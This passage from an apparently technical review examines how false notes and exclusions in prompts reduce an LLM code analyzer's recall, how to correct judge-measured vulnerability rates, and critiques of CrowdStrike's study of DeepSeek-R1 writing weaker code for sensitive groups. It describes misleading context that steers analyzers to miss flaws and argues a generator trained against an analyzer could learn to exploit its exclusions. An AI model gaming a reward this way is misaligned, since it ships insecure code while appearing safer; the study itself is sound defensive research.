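False assurances reduced recall for two of the four models, although the result for deepseek-v4-pro rests on only 29 functions and was not statistically significant. They also significantly reduced recall for four of seven further models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. They often improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

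Accuracy alone can hide this effect. A model that flags nearly everything loses little recall to a false assurance and can't raise many more false alarms. The researchers therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts toward its own claim:

Δ(assurance) = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | relevant true notes)

Δ(alarm) = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | relevant true notes)

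A = Δ(assurance) − Δ(alarm)

The researchers calculated the first shift on vulnerable functions and the second on repaired ones. If the model followed both kinds of note equally, *A* would be zero. In the seven further models, false assurances moved verdicts toward "safe" by 0.11 on average, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The mean of *A* was 0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. The researchers had settled on this test before running these models but published the plan only afterwards.

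The models' explanations suggest that the effect is so one-sided because a model is more likely to look for a check when told it is missing than when told it exists. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80 percent of false alarms but only 28 percent of false assurances. It could usually detect the false assurances, refuting 76 percent of them and 79 percent of the false alarms in a separate call that only asked it to check the claims. But it refuted every false assurance for only 36 of 57 functions, compared with every false alarm for 48 of 57, so proving that a check is absent may also be somewhat harder than finding one that exists.

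#### Attempts to make the analyzer check

Liu and Gao tried several ways of telling the analyzer not to trust the notes. Instructing it to quote the relevant code before relying on a note raised recall under false assurances by 11 points, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Printing the cited line beside each claim had no effect, even when the line plainly contradicted the claim.

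The most promising change was to relabel each assurance as something "to verify", which raised deepseek-chat's recall from 64 to 82 percent. But the researchers had selected this change from four options using the same functions on which they measured the gain. On new functions, recall rose only from 38 to 45 percent, which could be chance. An exclusion adjusted until it works on a handful of examples may likewise work less well on other code.

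Checking the claims in a separate call worked better. In the first call, the model receives the function and the claims, labels each claim confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the line that decides it. In the second call, the model judges the function. The prompt for this call includes the confirmed claims, the unclear claims marked as such, and the refuted claims under a heading that warns against relying on them. On 300 new pairs, with the method and hypotheses fixed in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's recall under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent and did not change its accuracy with true notes. For qwen-plus, recall under false assurances rose from 78 to 84 percent and recall with true notes fell by 5 points, but neither change was significant.

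The gain for deepseek-chat was about twice the loss that false assurances had caused on those functions. Refuting an assurance may do more than remove a false belief, because the refutation also identifies the missing check. This would explain why deleting the refuted claims helped less in an earlier comparison.

Precedents are the exclusions most like the notes in the study. A prompt might state that every caller checks `folder`, and the analyzer could accept this without looking at the callers. Exclusions could be more harmful than the notes because they often describe code the analyzer can't see or check. They also forbid a report, so an analyzer might obey an exclusion even after finding that its reason is false. However, precedents are usually true when teams write them, whereas the researchers invented their false notes. The study also covers only short C and C++ functions judged in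 isolation. Still, a team could adopt the separate check quite easily by having one call compare each precedent with the current code before another call uses it.

### A general plea to avoid false alarms

Some instructions don't name a specific pattern to ignore, such as the general request in Anthropic's prompt to avoid large numbers of false positives. These instructions could make the analyzer less likely to report flaws of any kind.

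*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. The study tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing the text around the code but not the code itself. The data included 435 pairs from PrimeVul and 2,212 vulnerable pieces of Python and Java code. There were three kinds of context, each with two wordings, and the table describes one wording of each. The last column gives the average difference in recall between reassuring and alarming versions, across both wordings, as a share of recall with a neutral prompt.

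| Context | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | A principal security engineer wrote the code | A newly hired junior developer wrote it | 18.4% |
| Purpose of the review | Recognizing safe code avoids delays from false alarms | Missing a flaw can lead to a security breach | 33.2% |
| Earlier result | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable | 23.5% |

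The sentence about false alarms is the most relevant to exclusions. It was literally true and didn't tell the models to ignore anything, but it reduced recall on the C and C++ pairs by an average of 25 percentage points compared with the neutral prompt. The warning about breaches hardly changed recall, perhaps because models already associate security reviews with breaches. The difference between the two versions ranged from 14 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 36 for Llama 4 Maverick.

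The plea lowered recall almost as much for obvious flaws as for subtle ones. Recall fell by about 27 points for types of flaw with a recognizable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice, and by about 30 points for types that require more reasoning. Most of the other kinds of context affected subtle flaws more than obvious ones.

Across 48 combinations of model, context and wording, a one-point increase in recall came with a 0.994-point increase in the false positive rate (95 percent confidence interval 0.916 to 1.073). Precision stayed between 49 and 55 percent. Shahriar and colleagues argue that the context makes a model more or less likely to label code vulnerable without helping it tell vulnerable code from safe code. They also examined nine flaws that GPT-5.2 flagged only when the prompt named an expert author, and found that the model had identified the actual problem in only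 two.

Correctly detected flaws and false alarms fell by nearly equal amounts partly because the test was hard. Half the functions were vulnerable, so a precision of about 50 percent is close to guessing. A model that can hardly tell the two versions of a function apart will lose about as many real flaws as false alarms when it flags less code. At a review gate, much of the safe code looks nothing like a vulnerable function, so a plea might remove more false alarms for each flaw it hides. The test also limited explanations to ten words, which left the models little room to check their initial answers.

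#### Where the two studies differ

The studies found that reassuring text can reduce recall, but their results for alarming text differ. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, telling models that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable made most of them flag safe code more often. In Liu and Gao's experiment, false alarms often had the opposite effect.

The most likely explanation is that the alarms differed. "Marked vulnerable" applies to the whole function, so the model has nothing specific to verify. When an alarm claims that line 12 lacks a check, the model can look at line 12 and find the check. The baselines also differed, because Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations, while the other study compared opposite statements with each other and with a neutral prompt. The models in *Trusting the Tool* could also reason at length before answering.

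Exclusions only push an analyzer toward judging code safe, so the disagreement about alarms matters little for them. Whether their text is general or specific matters more. A general request for fewer false alarms contains no claim that the analyzer could check, so a separate checking step can't correct it. That step can do more with a specific precedent, which does contain a claim to check.

### Real flaws lost in filtering

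A filter pass should discard only false alarms. Studies that use language models to filter static analyzer alarms show how often the models also discard real flaws. These filters mostly judge whether an alarm is correct rather than apply a list of exclusions, but both kinds of filter can make the same two errors, keeping a false alarm or discarding a real flaw.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng et al., 2026) tests several filters on 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software. Human reviewers had classified 105 as real bugs and 328 as false. The best filter, LLM4PFA, combines a language model with static analysis to decide whether the program can reach the bug. With four language models, it removed 94 to 98 percent of the false alarms but also discarded 12 to 25 percent of the real bugs. The researchers describe this as high recall, and a busy team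 may find it acceptable for ordinary bugs, but missing that share of security flaws would be serious.

The same result looks better on another reported measure, the share of discarded alarms that were false, which was 93 to 96 percent for LLM4PFA. That figure is high partly because false alarms outnumbered real bugs three to one to begin with. A reviewer who checked ten discarded alarms might well find no mistakes, even though the filter had removed a quarter of the real bugs.

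Wagner, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Complementary Security Analysis using Large Language Models*, tried not to discard any real flaws. Their models scored each alarm from 0 to 10 for how strongly they agreed with the static analyzer, and the filter removed only alarms that scored below 1. The table compares their best results with those for LLM4PFA, a basic prompt and the filters for agent skills. The numbers for agent skills are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

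| Alarms and filter | False alarms removed | Real flaws lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, LLM4PFA with four models | 94–98% of 328 | 12–25% of 105 |
| Tencent, Claude Opus 4 with a basic prompt | 26% of 328 | 17% of 105 |
| OWASP Benchmark, cautious filter | 62.5% of 128 | 0 of 275 |
| Industrial software project, cautious filter | 34% of 65 | 0 of 49 |
| Agent skills, fixed rule | about 18% of 533 | 1 of 315 |
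| Agent skills, model with nearby lines | about 64% of 533 | 30 of 315 |
| Agent skills, model with the whole function | about 81% of 533 | 115 of 315 |

Filters that remove more false alarms often lose more real flaws, but the basic prompt at Tencent did badly on both. In agent skills, the model that read the whole function discarded almost four times as many real flaws as the model that read only the nearby lines. Longer code may offer more apparent reasons to dismiss an alarm.

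The cautious filter could still lose real flaws despite its zeros. The industrial project had only 49 real flaws, so a filter that loses 6 percent of them in the long run would have about a 5 percent chance of losing none. The results also cover only the best models, some of which the researchers identified on the benchmark. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones could remove more false alarms at the same level of caution.

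Agents that can search the code have done better on some tests. When Xiong and Zhang gave alarms from the OWASP Benchmark to three coding agents, the best combination of agent and model reduced the false positive rate from over 92 percent to 6.3 percent. In a smaller study of C and C++ code from after the model's training cutoff, an agent with Claude Sonnet 4 identified 95.5 percent of the false alarms, while a simple prompt identified 36.4 percent. The agent's precision was also 95.5 percent. If this refers to the alarms it dismissed, about one in 22 was real. Xiong and Zhang warn that more aggressive filtering can suppress real vulnerabilities, and that the benefits depend heavily on the model and the type of flaw.

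Even a strong model can discard more real flaws than false alarms when few of its findings are false alarms. When GPT-5.6 Sol re-checked its own findings in the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, it did not keep nine reports, six of which described real flaws. It still kept about 98 percent of the real flaws it had found. The prompt for this step warned against dismissing an issue because the attack looked complex.

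### Exclusions that remain after the code changes

A precedent, like a dismissed finding, can remain in use after the reason for it no longer holds. Suppose only a nightly program calls `folder_size`, always with the same three folder names, so the team gives the analyzer a precedent that `folder_size` receives only fixed names. A year later, another developer adds a web page that passes a visitor's text to the function. The change doesn't touch `folder_size`, and the analyzer may rely on the precedent, treat the input as safe, and let the command injection through the review gate.

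The comments and settings that programmers use to silence static analyzer warnings create the same problem. Xiong and Zhang cite earlier research in which 50.8 percent of these suppressions no longer silenced any warning because the code had changed. Some of these outdated suppressions could hide a new flaw in the same place.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exclusions also accumulate in public collections of detection rules, which security teams use to recognize attacks. The paper proposes giving each exclusion an expiry or review date, so that somebody has to decide to keep it. It also proposes checking automatically, whenever somebody adds an exclusion, whether the affected rule is the only one that detects a particular attack technique. In one case, a maintainer had replaced five exclusions for file names such as `chrome.exe` with three full paths, which identify a program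 much more reliably because any file can be given one of those names.

A review date would suit exclusions in an analyzer's prompt too, but it can't help if the code changes the day after a review. For `folder_size`, it would be better to reconsider the precedent whenever a new part of the program calls the function. A static analyzer can list the callers, so this review could start automatically.

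### Training a generator against the analyzer

An author who knows about an exclusion could exploit it deliberately, but a code generator could end up doing much the same through training, without intending to. This is an argument about incentives and does not rest on an experiment.

Developers can train a generator by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-reward answers more likely. Suppose the reward is the share of tests that the code passes, minus one if the analyzer reports any flaw. The generator can write `folder_size` with a shell command or with a list. One of ten tests uses a wildcard such as `logs/*`, which only the shell version accepts, because the shell replaces wildcards with matching file names.

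| Version of `folder_size` | Tests passed | Reward without an exclusion | Reward if the analyzer ignores shell calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command, vulnerable | 100% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| List, not vulnerable to command injection | 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The exclusion shifts training from favoring the list to favoring the vulnerable version. It only removes the penalty for insecure code, but any small advantage in length, convenience or test results can then decide which version the generator learns. If the two versions performed equally well, training would favor neither, and the generator would probably keep whatever habit it already had.

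The effect would also be hard to notice. The generator would learn to avoid the flaws that the analyzer reports, so its measured vulnerability rate would fall. Developers who evaluated it with the same analyzer and exclusions could conclude that it had become more secure even if command injection had become more common. The harm could also spread further than a flaw missed in the review of one change, because a habit learned in training could affect code for every user of the generator.

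The effect might be small, because penalties for SQL injection could teach a generator to handle outside input carefully in general, including in shell commands. Without exclusions, every false alarm also becomes a penalty, so a generator could learn to avoid MD5 even for thumbnails, or to add pointless checks that satisfy the analyzer. The best exclusions for training are therefore narrow, such as a rule for commands that consist entirely of a constant. Developers could test the argument by training two copies of a generator, one with the exclusion and one without, and having a different analyzer or human reviewers check each copy's code for the excluded flaw.

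## How exclusions change a measured vulnerability rate

Exclusions can lower a measured vulnerability rate by removing false alarms or by hiding real flaws, and researchers can't tell from the rate alone how much each contributed. They can correct the rate only if they know how often the analyzer errs with the exclusions in its prompt.

### Errors that cancel

An analyzer flags part of the vulnerable code and part of the safe code, so

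measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 snippets, of which 300 are vulnerable, and researchers run the analyzer on them with and without exclusions.

| | Without exclusions | With exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable snippets flagged, of 300 | 270 | 225 |
| Safe snippets flagged, of 700 | 210 | 60 |
| Recall | 90% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 8.6% |
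| Measured rate | 48% | 28.5% |

With the exclusions, the measured rate is only 1.5 points below the true rate of 30 percent, even though the analyzer now misses 75 vulnerable snippets instead of 30. The rate is nearly right because 60 false alarms offset most of those misses.

This happens only near one particular true rate. If 10 percent of a generator's code were vulnerable, the same analyzer and exclusions would give a measured rate of 15.2 percent. If 60 percent were vulnerable, they would give 48.4 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the two kinds of error cancel exactly:

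false positive rate / (false positive rate + 1 − recall)

In the example, the measured rate equals the true rate when the true rate is 75 percent without exclusions, or 25.5 percent with them. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below this point and too low when it is above. A close match between the two rates for one generator is therefore weak evidence that the exclusions are well chosen.

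A change in exclusions can also be mistaken for a change in the code. A team that measured one version of a generator without exclusions and the next version with them could report a drop in the vulnerability rate from 48 to 28.5 percent even if both versions wrote identical code.

### Recovering the true rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

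true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, so the numerator is the measured rate minus the false positive rate, and the denominator is recall minus the false positive rate. Both cases in the example give the right answer:

- without exclusions: (0.48 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30
- with exclusions: (0.285 + 0.914 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.914 − 1) = 0.199 / 0.664 = 0.30

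Researchers have to re-estimate recall and specificity on code with known labels whenever they change the exclusions. If they kept the old error rates after adding exclusions, the estimator would give (0.285 − 0.30) / 0.60, or −2.5 percent, and they would notice the mistake because a rate can't be negative. For the generator with a true rate of 60 percent, the same mistake would turn the measured 48.4 percent into 30.7 percent, which looks plausible but is about half the true rate.

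The denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect analyzer and 0 for one that flags vulnerable and safe code equally often. The estimator is undefined when *J* is 0, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that the judge does better than chance. When *J* is just above 0, the estimator magnifies small errors. With a recall of 35 percent and a false positive rate of 30 percent, *J* is 0.05, so one more flagged snippet in every hundred raises the estimate by 20 percentage points.

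### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

Recall and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labeled snippets. Write *m* for the measured rate, *t* for the corrected rate, *r* for recall and *s* for specificity. If the analyzer judges *n* snippets, and the labeled set contains *n*₁ vulnerable and *n*₀ safe ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√[ *m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *t*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *t*)²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₀ ] / (*r* + *s* − 1)

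The terms under the root come from the sample of generated code, the estimate of recall and the estimate of specificity. Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this formula, with minor adjustments for small samples. The table applies the basic formula to the 1,000 snippets, assuming a separate labeled set of 100 vulnerable and 100 safe snippets.

| 95 percent interval | Without exclusions | With exclusions |
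|---|---|---|
| Measured rate, ignoring the analyzer's errors | 48% ± 3.1 points | 28.5% ± 2.8 points |
| Corrected rate | 30% ± 12.0 points | 30% ± 8.1 points |

The narrow interval around 48 percent is misleading because it reflects only sampling error in the code. The corrected intervals are much wider, but they include the true rate. The exclusions make the corrected rate more precise here because they improve specificity more than they reduce recall. Exclusions that hide real flaws can therefore still be useful for measurement if researchers know the new error rates. At a review gate, however, correcting the rate does not identify the 45 additional flaws that the analyzer misses.

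Generating more code would barely narrow the interval with exclusions. Even with unlimited snippets, it would shrink only to about ±7 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

Researchers can also estimate the interval by simulation. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs drawn from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers repeated the Rogan–Gladen correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for recall and specificity. The middle 95 percent of the results formed the interval. The simulation accounts for chance variation in the labeled set, but it still assumes that the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

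#### Whether the correction is worth the labels

Researchers could instead have human reviewers label 200 of the generator's snippets, chosen at random. In the example, the share of vulnerable snippets in that sample would have an interval of about ± 6.4 points, narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues also found that human labels alone gave narrower intervals than the correction for all seven language-model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. If recall and specificity are equal, the correction cannot beat human labels alone at any true rate unless both exceed about 85 percent. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark for comparing answers, one judge was accurate enough for the correction to do better than human labels alone.

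Newer methods combine the two approaches. Prediction-powered inference starts with the measured rate and adds the analyzer's average error on a labeled sample. Suppose reviewers find 62 vulnerable snippets among 200 chosen at random, and the analyzer flags 58 of the 200. The difference is 2 percentage points, so a measured rate of 28.5 percent is corrected to 30.5 percent. A refinement called PPI++ relies less on the analyzer when its verdicts are less informative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a finding from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that PPI++ makes better use of the labels than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no verdicts.

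The simple version of prediction-powered inference requires a labeled sample that resembles the code under study. In the example, if half of the labeled snippets were vulnerable instead of 30 percent, it would estimate a rate of about 36.7 percent. Rogan–Gladen would still give 30 percent because it uses separate error rates for vulnerable and safe code. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for Rogan–Gladen. Researchers can also label one set of code and reuse its error rates for many generators, but only if those rates are the same for each generator's code.

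### Comparisons between generators

Exclusions can break that condition. Suppose generators A and B each write 1,000 snippets, and 300 of each generator's snippets contain one flaw. An exclusion covers 10 percent of A's flaws and 50 percent of B's. For each generator, the analyzer reports none of the covered flaws and 90 percent of the others, and it raises 60 false alarms.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
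|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30% | 30% |
| Flaws outside the excluded class | 270 | 150 |
| Flaws flagged | 243 | 135 |
| False alarms | 60 | 60 |
| Measured rate | 30.3% | 19.5% |
| Corrected with the average recall of 63% | 39.9% | 20.1% |
| Corrected with each generator's own recall (81% and 45%) | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The generators are equally insecure, but their measured rates differ by 10.8 points. Both have the same number of false alarms, so false alarms don't contribute to the gap. The gap equals the true rate times the recall outside the excluded class times the difference between the excluded shares (0.30 × 0.90 × 0.40). If B's true rate were 40 percent, its measured rate would be only 23.1 percent, and it would still look safer than A.

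Correcting both rates with the same average recall makes the false difference almost twice as large. Using the formula from Fiedler, a researcher can calculate the error that arises when the recall and specificity used in the correction don't match a generator's own:

error = [*t* × (own recall − recall used) − (1 − *t*) × (own specificity − specificity used)] / *J* used

For B, this is 0.30 × (0.45 − 0.63) / 0.544, or −9.9 points. The lower *J* is, the larger the error.

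Fiedler found a severe case outside programming. Two language models judged the reasoning that two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had given for multiple-choice answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with Qwen's error rates put Gemma 33 points lower (95 percent interval, 19 to 49 points). Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval far too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the difference at about 15 points.

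Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between the two values. A large difference is a clear warning against a shared correction, but a small one doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. In mathematics, where the models were almost tied, the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Gemma a clear disadvantage. It is better to compare recall and specificity separately, because differences between them can cancel out in *J*. If the analyzer's recall is 10 points lower on one generator's code and its specificity is 10 points higher, *J* is the same for both generators, but both differences lower the measured rate for that code.

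#### Blind spots in studies of generated code

Like Manolov and colleagues, Andročec (2026) relies on using the same tools throughout to keep errors from distorting a comparison. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Claude Code and Codex wrote 400 web applications, half of them from prompts with an added paragraph of security requirements, and a fixed set of security scanners checked them all. The applications written from the prompts with the added paragraph had about 35 percent fewer findings each.

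But the scanners may not err equally often in both groups, because the security paragraph changed what the agents built. It roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications declared, and it often led the agents to add login systems to applications without users. Andročec also set aside 832 of 7,553 findings in classes that the test setup was known to produce by mistake. Like a list of exclusions, this could distort the comparison if one group had more real flaws in those classes. Andročec marked these findings instead of deleting them, so other researchers can check them.

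The same study had a blind spot that affected only the PHP applications. Known flaws in outside packages made up 1,471 of the remaining 6,721 findings, but Andročec ran no scanner for them on the 60 PHP applications. Progpilot, the static analyzer made for PHP, produced only four findings, so almost all the static findings for these applications came from Semgrep. Static analysis produced an average of 0.6 findings per PHP application, compared with 7.3 for Node.js and 7.0 for Python. Andročec warns readers about this before comparing the languages.

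A measured vulnerability rate can depend heavily on a few classes. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether mentioning an industry, such as healthcare or nuclear power, in a prompt changes the security of generated Python code. Two static analyzers flagged 14.0 percent of the code from neutral prompts and 11.4 percent from industry prompts. Without the tasks for two of the nine CWE types, unsafe loading of stored data and path traversal, the rates were 2.2 percent for neutral prompts and 2.5 percent for industry prompts, so the apparent benefit of industry prompts disappeared. Neither difference between the prompt types was statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the study found no effect. But excluding those two CWE types cut the measured rate by more than a factor of four under both kinds of prompt.

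The static analyzers flagged nothing in six of the nine types. The researchers labeled 90 of these programs by hand and found 24 vulnerable, including 14 of the 15 programs that tested for cross-site scripting. They counted the missed flaws by condition: 8 of 29 programs from neutral prompts, 10 of 29 from prompts with only the terminology changed, and 6 of 32 from industry prompts. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but counting missed flaws by condition is the right kind of check for a comparison.

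### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a comparison that depends on a language model's verdicts. The researchers gave 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography, to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They combined each task with 121 configurations of the system prompt, the general instructions that precede a user's request. A configuration could name a type of organization, a place or a group, or add nothing. They repeated each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts for each generator in the study.

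A language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Without extra words in the prompt, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable. When the prompt said the work was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent, or 8.2 percentage points. References to the Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also significantly increased the rate.

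Each configuration had 250 prompts. If the answers were independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 16 percentage points. But answers to the same task are not independent. CrowdStrike also does not say whether it adjusted its tests for the large number of configurations.

The comparison also changes both the type of system and the place at once. *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*, by midian182, cites an earlier Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's work, in which 22.8 percent of answers had flaws when the prompt mentioned industrial control systems without naming a group or region. If that figure comes from the same experiment, mentioning Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 points.

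Refusals also make the rates harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that DeepSeek refused 61 percent of requests on behalf of the Islamic State, and that 42.1 percent of the code for that group was flawed. If the second figure covers only the answers that contained code, about 16 percent of all requests produced flawed code, a lower rate than in the baseline. CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it treats refusals when calculating its rates. The same problem affects Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's study, in which DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest vulnerability rate, 1.8 percent, but wrote code for only 43 percent of the prompts.

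#### What 85 labeled answers can show

To check the judge, one person at CrowdStrike scored 85 randomly selected answers. The judge's accuracy in identifying vulnerable code was 91 percent, and its F1 score was 0.89. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

An accuracy of 91 percent means 77 correct verdicts out of 85. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 83 to 95 percent, using Wilson's method, which works well for small samples. The judge could therefore be wrong about 5 to 17 percent of such answers.

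F1 treats missed flaws and false alarms alike, so it doesn't show which kind of error the judge made. Both of these judges would match CrowdStrike's figures:

| | Judge that only misses flaws | Judge that only raises false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 32 | 32 |
| Missed flaws | 8 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 8 |
| True negatives | 45 | 45 |
| Recall | 80% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 15% |
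| Baseline of 19%, corrected | 24% | 5% |
| Tibet rate of 27.2%, corrected | 34% | 14% |

Whether the true baseline is about 5 percent or about 24 percent, the difference between the two conditions is around 10 points, so errors that are the same in both conditions can't explain CrowdStrike's result. If anything, they would make the real difference look smaller.

Judge errors that differ between conditions could explain the difference in measured vulnerability rates. If 20 percent of the code were vulnerable in both conditions, a false positive rate about 10 points higher in the Tibet condition would produce the whole difference. This could happen if sensitive words in the answer, such as an organization's name in a comment, made the judge flag secure code more often. Shahriar and colleagues found that a sentence about a programmer's experience changed how often models flagged the same code,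 so this is plausible. The judge could also miss more flaws in the Tibet condition, in which case the real effect would be larger than CrowdStrike reports.

The check on 85 answers can't distinguish between these possibilities. Even if all 85 came from DeepSeek-R1, they would average less than one per configuration, and some probably came from other generators. If the F1 score refers to the vulnerable class, the judge correctly flagged at least 31 of the 85 answers, or 36 percent, well above either of DeepSeek-R1's rates. CrowdStrike would have to report recall and specificity separately for the baseline and sensitive conditions to rule out the alternative explanation.

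CrowdStrike doesn't mention any exclusions in the judge's instructions, so there is no reason to attribute the difference to them. If the instructions did exclude a class of flaws, such as hard-coded secrets, the effect on the difference would depend on how often those flaws appeared in each condition.

Some of CrowdStrike's evidence is independent of the score. In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete web application in a prompt with many sensitive terms. They inspected the result and found no working login protection, even for the administration page. When they repeated the request, the application always had severe flaws, while the flaws in a football fan club's website were less serious. This supports the idea that the sensitive terms affect the code, but CrowdStrike gives no counts for the fan club site.

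### An independent attempt

gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes an effort to reproduce the result, carried out with Aditya Singh as part of the research training program MATS. They tested two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control. They saw no noticeable difference with a score from 1 to 5, or with yes-or-no questions about one type of flaw per task. A third test used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that checks generated code with static analysis, and it showed no noticeable difference either.

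| | CrowdStrike | gersonkroiz, first test |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | DeepSeek-R1, full 671-billion-parameter model, without outside filters | DeepSeek-R1, version not specified |
| Tasks | 50 in ten security areas | 20, chosen separately |
| Conditions | 121 configurations | two triggers and a control |
| Answers per condition | 250 | 100 |
| Judge | unnamed language model, score from 1 to 5 | unnamed language model, score from 1 to 5 |
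| Cut-off for "vulnerable" | not stated | 3 or higher |
| Baseline | 19% | about 85% |
| Human check of the judge | 85 answers | no systematic check |

A commenter on the post questioned the baseline of about 85 percent, suspecting that the tasks were too hard or that the grader was raising false alarms. gersonkroiz agreed that either was possible, adding that neither researcher had a background in security and that trying several variants of the tasks and the judge's prompt had not helped. After reading some of the baseline answers, the commenter concluded instead that DeepSeek was writing very insecure code.

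The commenter, a self-described security-conscious web developer rather than an expert, also suggested a separate rubric for each task. A rubric for a function that looks up a user in a database would count a parameterized query as secure and a query built by joining strings as insecure. gersonkroiz replied that the yes-or-no test already worked essentially this way, and guessed that CrowdStrike, which hasn't published its rubric, had used a single one for everything.

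False alarms alone could explain the gap between the two baselines only if they were extremely common. If the true rate were 19 percent in both experiments and the second judge caught every flaw, it would also have to flag about 81 percent of the safe answers. The commenter's reading makes that many false alarms unlikely. Different tasks and cut-offs are a better explanation. Many of the 20 tasks seem to have been simple requests with one obvious secure solution and one obvious insecure one. A score of 3 also may not meet CrowdStrike's standard, since its article mostly refers to severe vulnerabilities.

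A high baseline also makes an effect harder to detect. CrowdStrike's figures correspond to an increase of about 60 percent in the odds of vulnerable code, which would raise a baseline of 85 percent only to about 90 percent. With 100 answers per condition, a difference of 5 points would usually look like chance. The first test is therefore weak evidence about whether the effect exists, and gersonkroiz warns that the failure may result from the approach. The CyberSecEval test avoids the dispute over the grader, but the post doesn't give its rates, and a static analyzer can miss the same kinds of flaws in every condition.

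## How to test the analyzer and its exclusions against ground truth

CrowdStrike reported a baseline of 19 percent for DeepSeek-R1, while gersonkroiz reported about 85 percent. The judges' verdicts don't show which figure is closer to the truth. To find out, researchers need to identify the vulnerable code without relying on the analyzer. They use six main sources of such ground truth, each with its own blind spots.

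| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | Whether a flaw is real, even if that depends on the program's purpose | Flaws that the experts overlook or don't look for |
| Functions paired with their patches | That developers changed this code to repair a known flaw | Causes outside the function, and other flaws in the patched version |
| Flaws inserted on purpose | That a known weakness is in a known place | Whether an attacker can reach it |
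| Exploit tests | That an attack works | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Formal proof | Whether any input meets a stated condition for a flaw | Anything the condition leaves out |
| Static analyzers | That the code matches a rule | Flaws without a rule, and context that makes a match harmless |

### Expert labels and agreement between reviewers

One reviewer labeled all 1,080 programs in the study by Firouzi and Ghafari. A second reviewer independently labeled 108 of them, one for each task. The reviewers discussed their disagreements, and a faculty expert settled any that remained.

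The formula for Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement between reviewers, is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose reviewers A and B label the same 100 snippets.

| | B: vulnerable | B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: vulnerable** | 15 | 5 |
| **A: safe** | 5 | 75 |

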